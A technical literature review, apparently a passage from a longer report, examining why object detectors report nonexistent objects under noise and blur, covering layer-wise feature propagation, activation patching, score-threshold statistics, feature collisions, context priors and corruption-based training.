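They attribute this to a trained layer amplifying some patterns much more than others. Real images contain a lot of the patterns it amplifies, while random noise spreads evenly over all patterns. Suppose a layer has 100 input directions and multiplies one by 10 and the other 99 by 1. An input of size 1 in the amplified direction becomes size 10. Noise of size 0.1, spread evenly over all directions, becomes size 0.14, so the relative error falls from 10% to 1.4%.

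If the input is a weak pattern, lying in one of the other 99 directions, it comes out with size 1 and the same noise raises the relative error from 10% to 14%. A CIFAR-10 photograph shows a single main object, which should produce strong features. A patch of bare road in a street photograph may not, so the relative error could shrink around a car but not on the empty road beside it. Arora and colleagues measured errors for whole images, so their results don't show whether this happens.

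Deliberate attacks can make the disturbance grow. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tracked the same kind of relative error through the classifier Inception v3, averaging it over 30 images that an attack program had altered. In the top layer, the attack caused a far larger error than random noise did.

For attacks that targeted Inception v3 directly, at the higher of two strengths, a denoiser trained to restore pixel values removed more than 60% of the pixel change, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. The small change that remained grew from layer to layer. Another denoiser, trained to restore the network's final outputs, left more pixel noise than the attack had added, yet the error at the top of the network was close to that caused by random noise.

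Both studies fit the earlier comparison of optimised patterns with random noise. Whether a disturbance grows depends less on its size than on how closely it matches patterns the network amplifies. It is harder to tell whether the network would amplify motion blur, because the changes blur makes follow the edges of the scene. Neither study tested motion blur or measured false boxes.

### Robust Onion

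*Robust Onion* has the most detailed layer-by-layer analysis of detectors. It tests more than 40 versions of open-vocabulary detectors from six families: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World. The paper calls all its corruptions "noise", but the three main ones are pixelation, atmospheric turbulence and motion blur. Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again, and a generative model simulates the turbulence. Supplementary tests add salt-and-pepper noise, simulated camera noise, randomly dropped pixels, JPEG compression and fog.

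The backbone had the largest influence on how much accuracy a detector kept. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their accuracy even if their other parts and training data differed, with three exceptions out of 23. GLEE allows a fairly direct comparison because it is available with three backbones. The table shows its COCO results after the second of its three training stages.

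| GLEE backbone | Clean mAP | Kept under pixelation | Kept under turbulence | Kept under motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, convolutional | 55.0 | 52% | 27% | 59% |
| Swin-L, transformer | 60.4 | 69% | 54% | 73% |
| EVA-02, transformer | 62.0 | 85% | 52% | 75% |

The two transformers are also much larger than ResNet-50, so the table doesn't separate the effect of network type from that of size. Across all the detectors, size correlated with the share of accuracy kept on COCO at 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the corruption. The amount of training data correlated more weakly, at 0.35 to 0.42. Using more descriptive training captions or mentioning the poor image quality in test captions made little difference.

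These results support Michaelis and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that damage to the backbone's features is the main problem. They don't show which layers are responsible, because a new backbone replaces the early and late layers together.

To test whether the errors start in the early layers, the researchers compared the features of clean and heavily pixelated images at several depths in GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE. They used UMAP, a method that plots features with hundreds of dimensions as points on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together where possible. Clean and pixelated images form separate clouds of points if a layer responds to them differently, and overlapping clouds if it doesn't.

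The clouds were further apart after the second and fourth blocks of the backbone than in deeper layers. The maps looked similar at equal depths in all three detectors. The convolutional layers directly after the backbone made little difference. The clouds overlapped considerably after a later stage that exchanges information between feature grids of different sizes and combines it with the text. *Robust Onion* concludes that the shallow layers are the most vulnerable and cites two earlier studies that found the same pattern in image classifiers.

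The clouds for clean and pixelated images overlap more in deeper layers, whereas they should stay about as far apart if early errors passed through the network unchanged. The layers along the way seem to remove part of the difference between the clean and pixelated images, much as random noise faded in VGG-19.

Even when the clouds overlap, the features of individual images may have changed. Suppose corruption moves the features of an empty street to where the features of a street with a pedestrian normally are. They would still be inside the cloud of clean images. A hallucinated detection could involve this kind of change, because the network then responds to empty road much as it does to a real person. Measuring the distance between the features of each clean image and those of its corrupted copy would reveal the movement, which a comparison of whole clouds can miss.

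UMAP also distorts distances, and the comparison is based on how the maps look, not on a measured separation. The maps mostly show transformer blocks, and even the earliest features have already passed through two of them, so the maps don't show the first convolutions of a YOLO model. *Robust Onion* tested YOLO-World, which has convolutional layers, but left it out of the maps because the analysis focused on transformers.

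The paper measures accuracy with mAP and similar scores. Its sample images show wrong labels, missed small objects and several objects merged into one large box. These errors all involve real objects, and the paper doesn't count boxes on empty background.

### A first layer that hardly changes

By contrast, *PISA* (He, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that the output of the first convolution barely differs between clean and corrupted images in a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It also argues that Swin transformers, the backbones of many detectors, amplify small differences between similar images as the images pass through the network. On this view, much of the damage builds up in later layers.

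The evidence that the first layer is stable is a set of pictures of its output, with boxes around areas that look alike. He and colleagues also skip the usual step of normalising the image, which they say would amplify the effect of corruption. That step subtracts the average brightness and divides by a fixed number. The division scales the image and the noise equally, so it can't change the ratio between them. But leaving the average brightness in makes the clean signal larger, so the same noise is smaller relative to it, which may explain some of the stability.

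How much change a researcher sees also depends on the filter. By the earlier calculation, an edge filter passes on about ten times as much noise as one that averages nine pixels, and a first layer usually contains both kinds. Someone who looks only at a smooth colour channel could therefore see almost no change in a layer whose edge channels change a lot.

*PISA* replaces the detector's first layer with the CLIP layer, followed by a small trained module, to estimate what the features of a clean image would have been. The detector then adjusts itself towards that estimate during use. AP at an overlap of 0.5 on corrupted COCO images rose from 20.0 to 25.1 for GLIP and from 29.3 to 33.2 for Grounding DINO. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a replaced first layer, but the method also adds trained parts to every later block of the backbone, so the improvement can't be attributed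 to the first layer alone. Nor can the improvement from the repair in *Robust Onion*, which adds trained parts at every layer of the backbone. AP again doesn't show whether there were fewer invented objects.

The findings of *PISA* and *Robust Onion* conflict less than they appear to. Both papers describe deep features as more resistant to corruption than shallow ones, at least in some backbones. *PISA* examined a single convolution, while the first map in *Robust Onion* shows features after two transformer blocks. Both could be right if the first convolution is fairly stable and differences grow in the next few blocks.

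### Putting clean features into a corrupted pass

Comparing features only shows where they change, while activation patching can show which changes cause an error. A researcher runs the network on a clean image, saves the internal values, and copies some of them into a run on the corrupted image. If the error disappears, those values were enough to prevent it.

Replacing a layer's entire output with clean values makes early layers look more important than they are. Doing this at the first layer gives every later layer clean input, so the detector produces exactly its clean result, whether or not the early layers have any special role. The same replacement at a deeper layer may not restore the clean result, because the finer feature grids branch off earlier and still carry corrupted values. A fair comparison between layers therefore requires replacing only part of each layer's output.

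Borkar and Karam tested partial swaps in AlexNet, restoring between 10% and 90% of the filters in one layer at a time, starting with the most susceptible. Without any restoration, the network classified 57% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 24% of noisy ones and 23% of blurred ones, averaged over six strengths of each distortion. Restoring half of the filters in any single convolutional layer recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the damage is concentrated in some filters within each layer. Since restoration worked at every depth they tested, the result doesn't single out the early layers.

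In the question-answering models, Piórczyński and colleagues restored one component of a transformer block at a time, while the connection around that component still carried corrupted values. With one exception, restoring a single component recovered no more than about half of the lost accuracy, and the best place to restore differed between models. These networks are therefore unlikely to share one layer where the errors start.

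Another of their tests slightly supports the idea that the errors start in the early layers. They trained a small network to predict the clean features at each position from the corrupted features at the same position. It recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy, and only in a shallow layer. Recovering more would probably require information from the rest of the image. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), adding noise inside a small classifier during processing improved its robustness most when the noise was added in the convolutional layers, which come before the fully connected ones, but the errors may not begin in the layers where this remedy works best.

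### A test for invented objects

These swaps measured correct answers, and a test of the early-layer hypothesis would have to measure invented boxes. It could start with the false boxes from a paired test, preferably those whose scores rose a lot, and then proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and save the output of every layer.
2. Run it on the corrupted copy, but replace part of one layer's output with clean values. For example, replace a quarter of the channels in the area that affects the false box.
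3. Record the score of the candidate that became the false box.
4. Repeat this with other groups of channels and other layers, always replacing the same share.
5. Reverse the swap by putting corrupted values into the clean run, and see whether the false box appears.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why it is useful to patch in both directions. Patching clean values into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore normal behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run shows which ones normal behaviour depends on.

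The effect of a swap can be expressed as the share of the score increase that it removes:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{swapped}}}{s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{clean}}}$$

If noise raised a candidate's score from 0.05 to 0.65 and the swap lowers it to 0.20, $R$ is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, notes that scores like $R$ can exceed 1 if a swap overshoots, or fall below 0 if it makes the error worse.

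The early-layer hypothesis predicts that restoring the clean values of a small group of edge filters in the first layers removes most false boxes, while restoring the same number of other filters removes far fewer. Putting the corrupted values of those edge filters into a clean run should also be enough to create the false boxes. If no small group of early filters has these effects but a small group in a later layer does, the error probably arises later.

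The test needs controls because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* warns, clean values may not fit the corrupted values around them. In a detector, a clean patch inside noisy features creates a border that could itself remove or create a box. Researchers could also copy in features from the same image with different random noise. If those features remove the false box as often as clean ones do, the box depended on the exact noise pattern, and disturbing that pattern was enough to remove it.

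The researchers would also have to count missed objects, because a swap that lowers every score in the area would remove correct detections of people along with false ones. If they counted only false boxes, that swap would look like a success.

To compare layers fairly, researchers could also add random disturbances of equal relative size at different depths of a clean run and count the new boxes and missed objects. Arora and colleagues injected noise in this way but measured only how much the features changed. If a disturbance in the second layer produced many more false boxes than an equally large one in the twentieth, it would make sense to focus mainly on the early layers.

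Researchers could also make a simpler comparison, without swapping. For each false box in a noisy image of a road, they could choose similar patches of the same road where no box appeared, and measure how much the features of each patch changed from layer to layer. If the patch with the false box already stands out in the first few layers, its noise pattern was probably unusual from the start. If all the patches change by similar amounts until the middle of the network and then diverge, the first layers supplied the disturbance, but later layers turned it into a false detection.

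## Why does a disturbed feature come out as an object instead of background?

The detector's head scores thousands of candidates in every image, so noise or blur can create a false box by pushing just one background candidate's score above the confidence threshold. This can happen because the head never learned how to score noisy background, because a disturbed patch resembles an object by chance, or because the surroundings make an object likely at that spot. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. A face detector has reported faces in images of pure noise, which supports chance resemblance, but the main studies of surroundings used clean photographs.

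### Thousands of chances per image

For each candidate, a YOLO head computes a raw score $z$, called a logit, and turns it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a logit of −6 gives about 0.0025.

Take the 8,400 candidates of a 640-pixel YOLO image and assume that all of them are background, that there is only one class, and that the threshold is at a logit of 0. If the logits follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation (spread) $\sigma$, the expected number of false candidates is

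$$8{,}400 \times P\!\left(Z > \frac{-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The means and spreads below are assumed values, not measurements from a real detector.

| Mean logit | Spread | False candidates per image |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0.000008 |
| −6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| −6 | 2 | 11 |
| −8 | 1.5 | 0.0004 |

Increasing the spread from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the count by about 32,000. Lowering the mean by 2 then divides it by more than 600. A modest change in how noise affects the scores can therefore determine whether a detector almost never reports nonexistent objects or does so in many images.

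This can also explain why the same noise causes misses in one detector and false boxes in another. Suppose the logits of real objects average 1.5 with a spread of 1 on clean images, so 7% of them fall below the threshold, and noise increases every spread to 1.5. In detector A, the means stay the same, so it produces 0.27 false candidates per image and misses 16% of the objects. In detector B, noise also lowers every logit by 2, so it produces only 0.0004 false candidates per image but misses 63% of the objects. Most published counts look more like detector B's.

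A detection head computes its logit as a weighted sum of features plus a fixed offset. Training makes the offset strongly negative because nearly all candidates are background. If noise or blur weakens the features, the logit moves towards that offset and the detector leans towards background. If noise adds to the features instead, as it can when it passes through a rectifier, the logit may go up or down, depending on the weights.

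The calculation leaves out several things, including the tendency of neighbouring candidates to go wrong together. This doesn't change the average number of false candidates per image, but it does change how they are spread across images. If candidates were independent, an average of 0.27 would mean that about 23% of images have at least one false candidate. If false candidates always came in groups of nine, only about 3% of images would have any, and duplicate removal would leave roughly one box in each of those images.

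A detector with more classes has more chances to report a false object. With 80 classes and the same bell curve for each, about 21 of the 672,000 scores per image would be false detections at a spread of 1.5. Reducing that to 0.27 would require a mean of about −7.4 instead of −6. The real effect is probably smaller, because the scores of different classes at the same place depend on the same features.

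Some parts of the background look more like objects than others. If 20 of the 8,400 candidates lie on posts, shadows or other object-like patches and have a mean logit of −3, then at a spread of 1.5 they produce 0.46 false candidates per image, more than the other 8,380 together. So even when noise causes a false box, the box may well appear where the scene already looked a little like an object.

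### How a detector represents "nothing here"

RetinaNet and recent YOLO versions give each class its own score and have no output for background, so a candidate counts as background when all its class scores are low. Older YOLO versions also predict objectness, the estimated chance that a candidate contains an object of any kind, and multiply the class scores by it.

The second stage of Faster R-CNN has a background output that competes with the classes:

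$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{bg}}} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this design, the score for "person" can rise without any new evidence for a person. If we ignore the other classes, a person logit of 1 and a background logit of 6 give a person score of 0.007. If noise lowers the background logit to 0.5 and the person logit stays at 1, the score rises to 0.62. This can't happen with separate scores, because the person score then depends only on the person logit. But if noise raises all logits by the same amount, every separate score rises while the competing scores stay the same.

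In the original DETR, "no object" competes with the classes in the same way. Most of its 100 queries return "no object" because few photographs contain close to 100 objects. Many later transformer detectors, including RT-DETR, score each class separately instead, so results for "transformers" don't all describe the same kind of output.

Two-stage detectors have an extra chance to reject background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) reports that for a 640-by-480 image, RetinaNet scores 163,206 candidate boxes, while the second stage of Faster R-CNN receives only 1,000. Those 1,000 are the regions that the first stage rated most like objects, so the counts don't imply that RetinaNet is 163 times as likely to report a false box. The extra chance to reject background is still consistent with Borji's result that a white-noise background increased the number of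 boxes from FCOS and SSD but not from Faster R-CNN.

Miller and colleagues studied which step inside a detector causes it to miss objects. In most cases, a candidate box fitted the object well, but no class scored above 0.3, so the detector treated the object as background. This explained 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's on COCO, 54% and 67% on 7,363 photographs taken in poor light, and 83% and 95% on images from robots underground. Changing the backbone had little effect on the shares for COCO or the poor-light photographs.

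These figures concern missed objects, but a hallucinated detection is the opposite error in the same decision. They suggest that detectors are often weak at telling objects from background, including in dark images, which usually contain more sensor noise. They don't show how often detectors mistake background for an object.

The result can depend heavily on how broadly the "nothing" option is defined. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested CLIP, which matches an image to the closest of several short texts. The texts described a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or "none of the above". Some of the test images were regions of photographs that look a little like a face, cut into 64 tiles and shuffled until no face was left. The larger of two CLIP models still labelled 87% of these shuffled images "human", as well as 87% of patches in a single flat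 colour.

Chen and colleagues then used four texts per category and described the last option in concrete terms, for example as a texture or pattern that isn't a face. On the same images, the rates fell to 20% and 0%. The better description of "nothing" removed most of the false humans, though using four texts instead of one may account for part of the drop. The test also differs from object detection in noisy images, because CLIP had to choose one of five answers, whereas a detector can return no box, and shuffled tiles aren't sensor noise.

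Detectors that accept class names as text have a similar weakness. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran YOLO-World on 179 street photographs at a threshold of 0.1. It produced no false positives when the prompt was "object" and 561 when the prompt was "object . animal . person". Each photograph had only one labelled object, so many of the 561 were probably real things without a label. The comparison shows how much the prompt affects what counts as background, but not how many objects the detector invented.

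### Background learned from clean images

During training, background is whatever the annotators left unlabelled, such as road, sky and walls. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, 2020) points out that no dataset can include examples of everything a detector should reject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022), on laser scanners, adds that a detector learns the boundary between objects and background from the samples it has. If some kinds of background are rare or absent, the detector may mistake them for objects. Both papers discuss unfamiliar objects, but a clean training set also lacks examples of noisy road.

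A made-up head with two features shows the problem. People score 6 for texture and 8 for outline, and clean road scores 1 for both. Noise raises the texture of the road to 9 and its outline to 2, because some false edge fragments line up. Consider two rules the head could have learned:

- Report a person if texture plus outline is above 8.
- Report a person if outline is above 4.5.

Both rules give the right answer on every clean image. On the noisy road, the first rule adds up to 11 and reports a person, while the second correctly reports nothing. Training only on clean images of road and people does not favor either rule.

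Real training sets contain rough background such as gravel, hedges and leaves, which have plenty of texture but no person-like outline. A head that used the first rule would make errors on them, and training would correct it. Noisy road may look enough like gravel for this correction to help there too. The explanation is therefore strongest for disturbances that resemble nothing in ordinary photographs, such as the coloured strips from radio interference that YOLOv8 reported as trucks.

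### When background has the features of an object

Even a perfectly trained head can't separate two patches if the backbone gives them the same features. If $f$ is the backbone and $g$ is the head, then

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x_1)) = g(f(x_2))$$

In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (later known as HOGgles), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) looked for such collisions in a detector from before deep learning. The detector used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a patch into small cells and, for each cell, records how strong the edges are in each direction, relative to the local contrast. It does not record colour or the exact position of an edge within its cell.

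To find out what an image patch looks like in terms of these features, the researchers rebuilt a picture from the features alone. A program first learned about 1,000 pairs from roughly a million image patches. Each pair consists of a small image fragment and the HOG pattern that goes with it. For a new patch with features $\phi$, the program finds a few HOG patterns that add up to $\phi$, and then adds up the matching image fragments with the same weights:

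$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \lVert V\alpha - \phi \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1, \qquad \hat{x} = U\alpha^*$$

The columns of $V$ are the HOG patterns, those of $U$ are the image fragments, and $\lambda$ keeps the number of fragments small.

In one photograph, the detector reported a car in a patch of water. The water looks nothing like a car, but the picture rebuilt from its features does. Other high-scoring false alarms for cars, chairs and people also looked like the reported object when rebuilt from their features. Some of these were wrong labels on real objects, such as a bus reported as a chair and cherries reported as a person, but the car in the water is a hallucinated detection. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm probably wouldn't remove them.

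To test whether the rebuilt pictures carry useful information, they asked online workers to sort 2,000 rebuilt objects into 20 classes. The workers were right 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard HOG diagram and 5% for guessing.

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a second experiment, in which people scored windows in place of the head. For each of several classes, the researchers collected about 5,000 high-scoring windows from the detector, of which around 20% were correct. They showed each rebuilt window to 25 viewers, who decided whether it contained the object, and averaged the answers into a score. The viewers ranked the windows about as well as the detector for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. When they judged the original colour patches of chairs instead, they were almost always right.

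The experiment supports the idea that much of the necessary information was lost before the head classified the features. But the rebuilt pictures also lose detail, as the 38% shows, so part of the gap between the two versions may come from the pictures rather than from HOG. The program also builds the pictures from fragments of real photographs, which could make a vague pattern look too much like a real object.

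HOG measures edges relative to the local contrast, so it amplifies faint patterns in dark or flat areas. When Vondrick and colleagues rebuilt a photograph of a man in a dark room from its HOG features, the result showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a viewer would not normally notice. Sensor noise in a dark patch should be amplified too, although they didn't test noisy images. This effect is probably weaker in a YOLO network, because batch normalisation doesn't rescale each patch separately.

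Learned features also differ from HOG in that training can change them. If water and cars produce similar features and the training photographs contain both, training on the resulting errors makes those features more distinct. Clean training photographs can't do the same for noisy road and people, because they contain no noisy road. Collisions may therefore be rarer in modern detectors on clean photographs but still occur on corrupted ones. Vondrick and colleagues also reconstructed images, though blurry ones, from the features in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but they examined a detector's errors only for HOG.

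Later work on a deep face detector gives this some support. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) collected 5,000 images of everyday objects that seem to have a face, such as a stain with two eyes and a mouth. It tested RetinaFace, a neural network trained on human faces. The smaller of two versions had an AP of 9.8 on these illusory faces after extra training on human faces, but 16.7 after extra training on animal faces. On a map of the network's features, illusory faces were closer to animal faces than to human ones. Extra training on images with Gaussian noise or motion blur also raised the AP slightly.

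So illusory faces and animal faces have similar features in this network, and a detector that learns to detect one starts to detect the other. However, an illusory face has a real face-like arrangement, and the photographs were clean. Chen and colleagues found no sign that YOLOv8 responds to that arrangement. In 400 photographs, it reported a person in 6.5% of the face-like regions and in 6.25% of crops from the background. Something else in the crops, perhaps including parts of real people, must have caused those detections.

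### Objects in random patterns

Noise can also produce an object-like pattern by chance. Hamilton and colleagues used two simple mathematical models to work out when this is most likely.

The first model describes an image as a sum of basic patterns, from coarse to fine. A face needs a certain amount $a$ of each pattern. The noise supplies a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the detector tolerates deviations of about $\gamma$. The likelihood of a match for one pattern is then

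$$P(a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)}}\; e^{-a^2/2(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)}$$

The likelihood of a match is highest when $\gamma^2 + \sigma^2 = a^2$, or roughly when the noise is as strong as the pattern it has to match. With $a = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, noise of strength 1 almost never produces a match. Noise of strength 10 is near the best value, and at 100 the likelihood is about six times lower. All the patterns have to match at once, so the model multiplies their likelihoods. Very coarse noise lacks the detail to form a face, and very fine noise rarely forms one because too many details would have to be right.

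The second model looks for parts. A face counts as present if each of four regions contains exactly one feature of the right kind (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) and none of the other three kinds. If noise produces an average of $\lambda$ features of each kind per region, the probability is

$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-4\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

This peaks at about 0.00007 when $\lambda = 0.25$. At $\lambda = 1$, it drops to 0.0000001 because wrong features nearly always interfere.

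The same formula suggests that noise is more likely to imitate objects with fewer parts. For an object with two parts, it becomes $\lambda^2 e^{-4\lambda}$, with a maximum of about 0.034, over 400 times the value for four parts. A distant pedestrian a few pixels wide has few visible parts, so chance patterns should resemble small objects much more often than large, detailed ones. Hamilton and colleagues didn't test this, and a real detection head doesn't check parts so strictly.

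One experiment tested whether people see the most faces in noise with a medium level of detail. Fourteen people looked at 90 images of pure noise, three times each, and counted the faces. The images had fine detail filtered out to different degrees. People reported the most faces when the filter removed most patterns that repeat more than about 16 times across the image, and fewer when the noise was coarser or finer.

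The researchers then ran their retrained versions of RetinaFace on 5,000 noise images and counted every detection with a confidence above 0.1. The number of faces detected again peaked at a medium level of detail. Viola-Jones, an older face detector that doesn't use a neural network, also had a peak. The images contained no faces, so every detection was hallucinated, which shows that a deep detector can report objects in noise alone.

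We can't tell from this experiment how often a detector in normal use would do so. The threshold of 0.1 is low, and some of the retrained versions had learned to accept illusory or animal faces. The experiment also covers only faces, which have an unusually simple and regular layout.

The noise also differs from ordinary sensor noise. Independent noise in every pixel contains fine and coarse patterns in equal strength and would fall at the fine end of the scale, where people and detectors reported few faces. That may be one reason grainy images cause so few false boxes. But cameras often smooth their images, which removes the finest grain and leaves larger blotches. Smoothed noise could be more likely than raw noise to resemble an object, even though it changes each pixel less.

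### Objects that usually belong there

A detector can also report an object because the rest of the image makes that object likely. Kayhan and colleagues' study of missing bicycle parts is the clearest example. Their dataset, DelftBikes, has 10,000 photographs of bicycles in similar positions, with 22 parts marked on each. When a part was missing, the annotators drew a box where it would normally be. Kayhan and colleagues trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the parts that were present, and tested them on the other 2,000.

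| Detector | Present parts found | Missing parts reported anywhere | Missing parts reported, overlap of 0.1 | Missing parts reported, overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 79% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | 77% | 64% | about 20% |

The overlap is measured against the box where the annotators expected the missing part. For parts that were present, detections had to overlap by at least 0.5. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had similar AP, but RetinaNet detected more than twice as many parts that were not there.

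These rates probably overestimate hallucination. The "missing" group includes parts behind something else, which make up about 42% of it, and some of those were partly visible. The paper doesn't state a confidence threshold, so many boxes may have had low scores, and a different cut-off could explain some of the gap between detectors. The bicycles are also all in nearly the same place in the image, so the study can't separate the effect of the other parts from the effect of position.

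*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) changes the surroundings instead. The researchers cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the image in small steps. In one example, a pasted keyboard led a strong version of Faster R-CNN to report a couch in the area below a table. In another, a pasted bear led to new detections of a kite, a knife and a mobile phone in different positions.

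Across 29 images, the pasted object changed the other detections in 10% to 76% of positions, depending on how closely the boxes had to match those in the original image. Even when it covered none of the original boxes, the range was 2% to 22%. These numbers include lost objects, changed labels and shifted boxes, so they don't measure how often detectors invent objects.

Expectation is only one possible reason for the changes. Pasting creates hard edges that don't occur in normal photographs. The features inside a box also depend on pixels well outside it, and a change in one box can affect which neighbouring boxes duplicate removal deletes. One test in the paper comes close to adding noise. YOLOv3 had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra", and when the researchers filled the area outside its box with random values, the label changed to "dog". Noise in one place can evidently change a detection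 elsewhere, although this is a single case and involves a wrong label rather than an invented object.

Does corruption make detectors rely more on expectation? There is a good theoretical reason why it might. For an ideal observer, the log-odds of an object are the sum of two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{object}\mid\text{pixels})}{P(\text{nothing}\mid\text{pixels})} = \log\frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{nothing})} + \log\frac{P(\text{pixels}\mid\text{object})}{P(\text{pixels}\mid\text{nothing})}$$

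The first term is the expectation from position and context, and the second is the evidence from the patch itself. Noise and blur move the second term towards 0.

Suppose 95% of bicycles have a front wheel, so the first term is 2.9. In a clean photograph of a bicycle without one, the empty space contributes −5, and the probability of a wheel is 11%. If blur reduces that contribution to −1, the probability rises to 87%. A person at one particular spot on a road has a prior chance of 1 in 1,000, so losing the evidence only brings the probability back to 0.1%.

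By this reasoning, corruption should cause hallucinated objects where something is almost always present, such as a part on an inspection line, and missed objects almost everywhere else. This would fit the published counts, which mostly come from scenes where objects can be anywhere. But detectors only approximate an ideal observer, and DelftBikes and the pasting experiments used photographs without added noise or blur. A simple test would be to add noise and blur to the DelftBikes test images and count the boxes detectors draw where parts are absent.

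### Which explanations hold under noise and blur?

The candidate calculation applies to all of these explanations, since each describes how a few background scores could get close to the threshold. The table ranks the explanations by how directly researchers have tested them on corrupted images.

| Explanation | Evidence with noise | Evidence with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Chance resemblance | RetinaFace reported faces in pure noise | Random blurs made YOLOv3 report a person, a boat and a car in one empty patch (selected examples) |
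| Background that training didn't cover | FCOS and SSD returned more boxes on white noise than on plain white; RT-DETR reported smoke in noisy images without clouds | Indirect at best |
| Background with the features of an object | HOGgles used clean photographs | HOGgles used clean photographs |
| Expectation from position and context | DelftBikes used clean photographs | DelftBikes used clean photographs |

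The table orders the causes by strength of evidence, so a cause lower down may turn out to be more common. The explanations overlap. For example, a random pattern that resembles a face presumably produces face-like features, and the head then accepts it because it never learned to reject such patterns from clean training images. For blur, all the evidence is weak. Collisions and expectation seem more plausible than pure chance, because blur adds no random pattern, but that is a guess.

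If a false box recurs across several noisy copies of a photograph, chance resemblance is unlikely, and further checks could separate the other explanations:

- If the box came from a look-alike patch, it should disappear when someone replaces that patch with plain road.
- If it came from expectation, changing the surroundings should remove it even when the patch stays the same.
- If the head simply scores noisy background too high, boxes should appear in many places, including on images of pure noise of the same strength.

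## Do training on corrupted images and denoising reduce hallucinated detections?

Training on corrupted images makes detectors more accurate on corrupted images, but a literature search found no study that counted hallucinated detections before and after such training. Most studies of remedies report only AP or mAP, so a higher score could come from fewer missed objects, fewer false boxes or both. Denoising images before detection has had mixed effects on those scores. In at least one published example, restoring an image made a detector report a car that wasn't there.

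### Training on corrupted images

A detector trained only on clean photographs is never corrected for giving a high score to noisy road. Researchers therefore add noise, blur or other changes to copies of the training images and keep the original boxes. The detector then learns from noisy people with a box, which should reduce misses, and from noisy road without one, which should reduce false boxes. But a detector that learns to accept faint, grainy people may also accept some grainy patches of road, so researchers have to count the false boxes to find the net effect.

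Training on one type of corruption often does little to improve performance on another. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning an image classifier on one corruption did not improve its results on others. One likely reason is that different corruptions require different adjustments. A network can reduce the effect of noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but averaging can't restore the fine edges lost to blur.

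Michaelis and colleagues could not train on the 15 test corruptions under the rules of their 2019 benchmark, so they added a stylised copy of each training photograph instead. A style-transfer program made each copy by replacing the photograph's surface texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. Objects roughly keep their outlines, so texture becomes a less reliable clue. In the made-up detection head described earlier, the rule that adds texture and outline together would fail on a road covered in busy brushstrokes, so training should push the head towards the rule that uses outline alone. This suggests that training on stylised images could reduce false boxes in noisy images of roads, but the experiment measured only AP.

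Five years later, Ofori-Oduro and Amer, in *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions*, did train on the 15 corruptions. They first tried the plain method on YOLOv4, adding distorted copies equal in number to half the Pascal VOC training set. Average mAP rose by 10.1 points on corrupted images and fell by 1.3 on clean ones. The unmodified detector's clean mAP had a standard deviation of only 0.16 across five training runs, so that drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

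Their own method avoids the loss by distorting only 75% of the pixels in each copy. For a given photograph and corruption, a program makes 100 distorted versions, uses them to estimate how the value of each selected pixel varies, and draws a new value from that distribution.

| Detector and test set | Training images | AP, clean | AP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | Standard | 80.5 | 48.6 |
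| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | Standard and stylised | 80.4 | 56.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Standard | 36.3 | 18.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Stylised only | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Standard and stylised | 34.6 | 20.4 |
| YOLOv4, Pascal VOC | Standard | 83.3 | 52.5 |
| YOLOv4, Pascal VOC | Standard and partly distorted | 83.3 | 62.0 |
| YOLOv4, COCO | Standard | 40.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLOv4, COCO | Standard and partly distorted | 40.8 | 32.8 |

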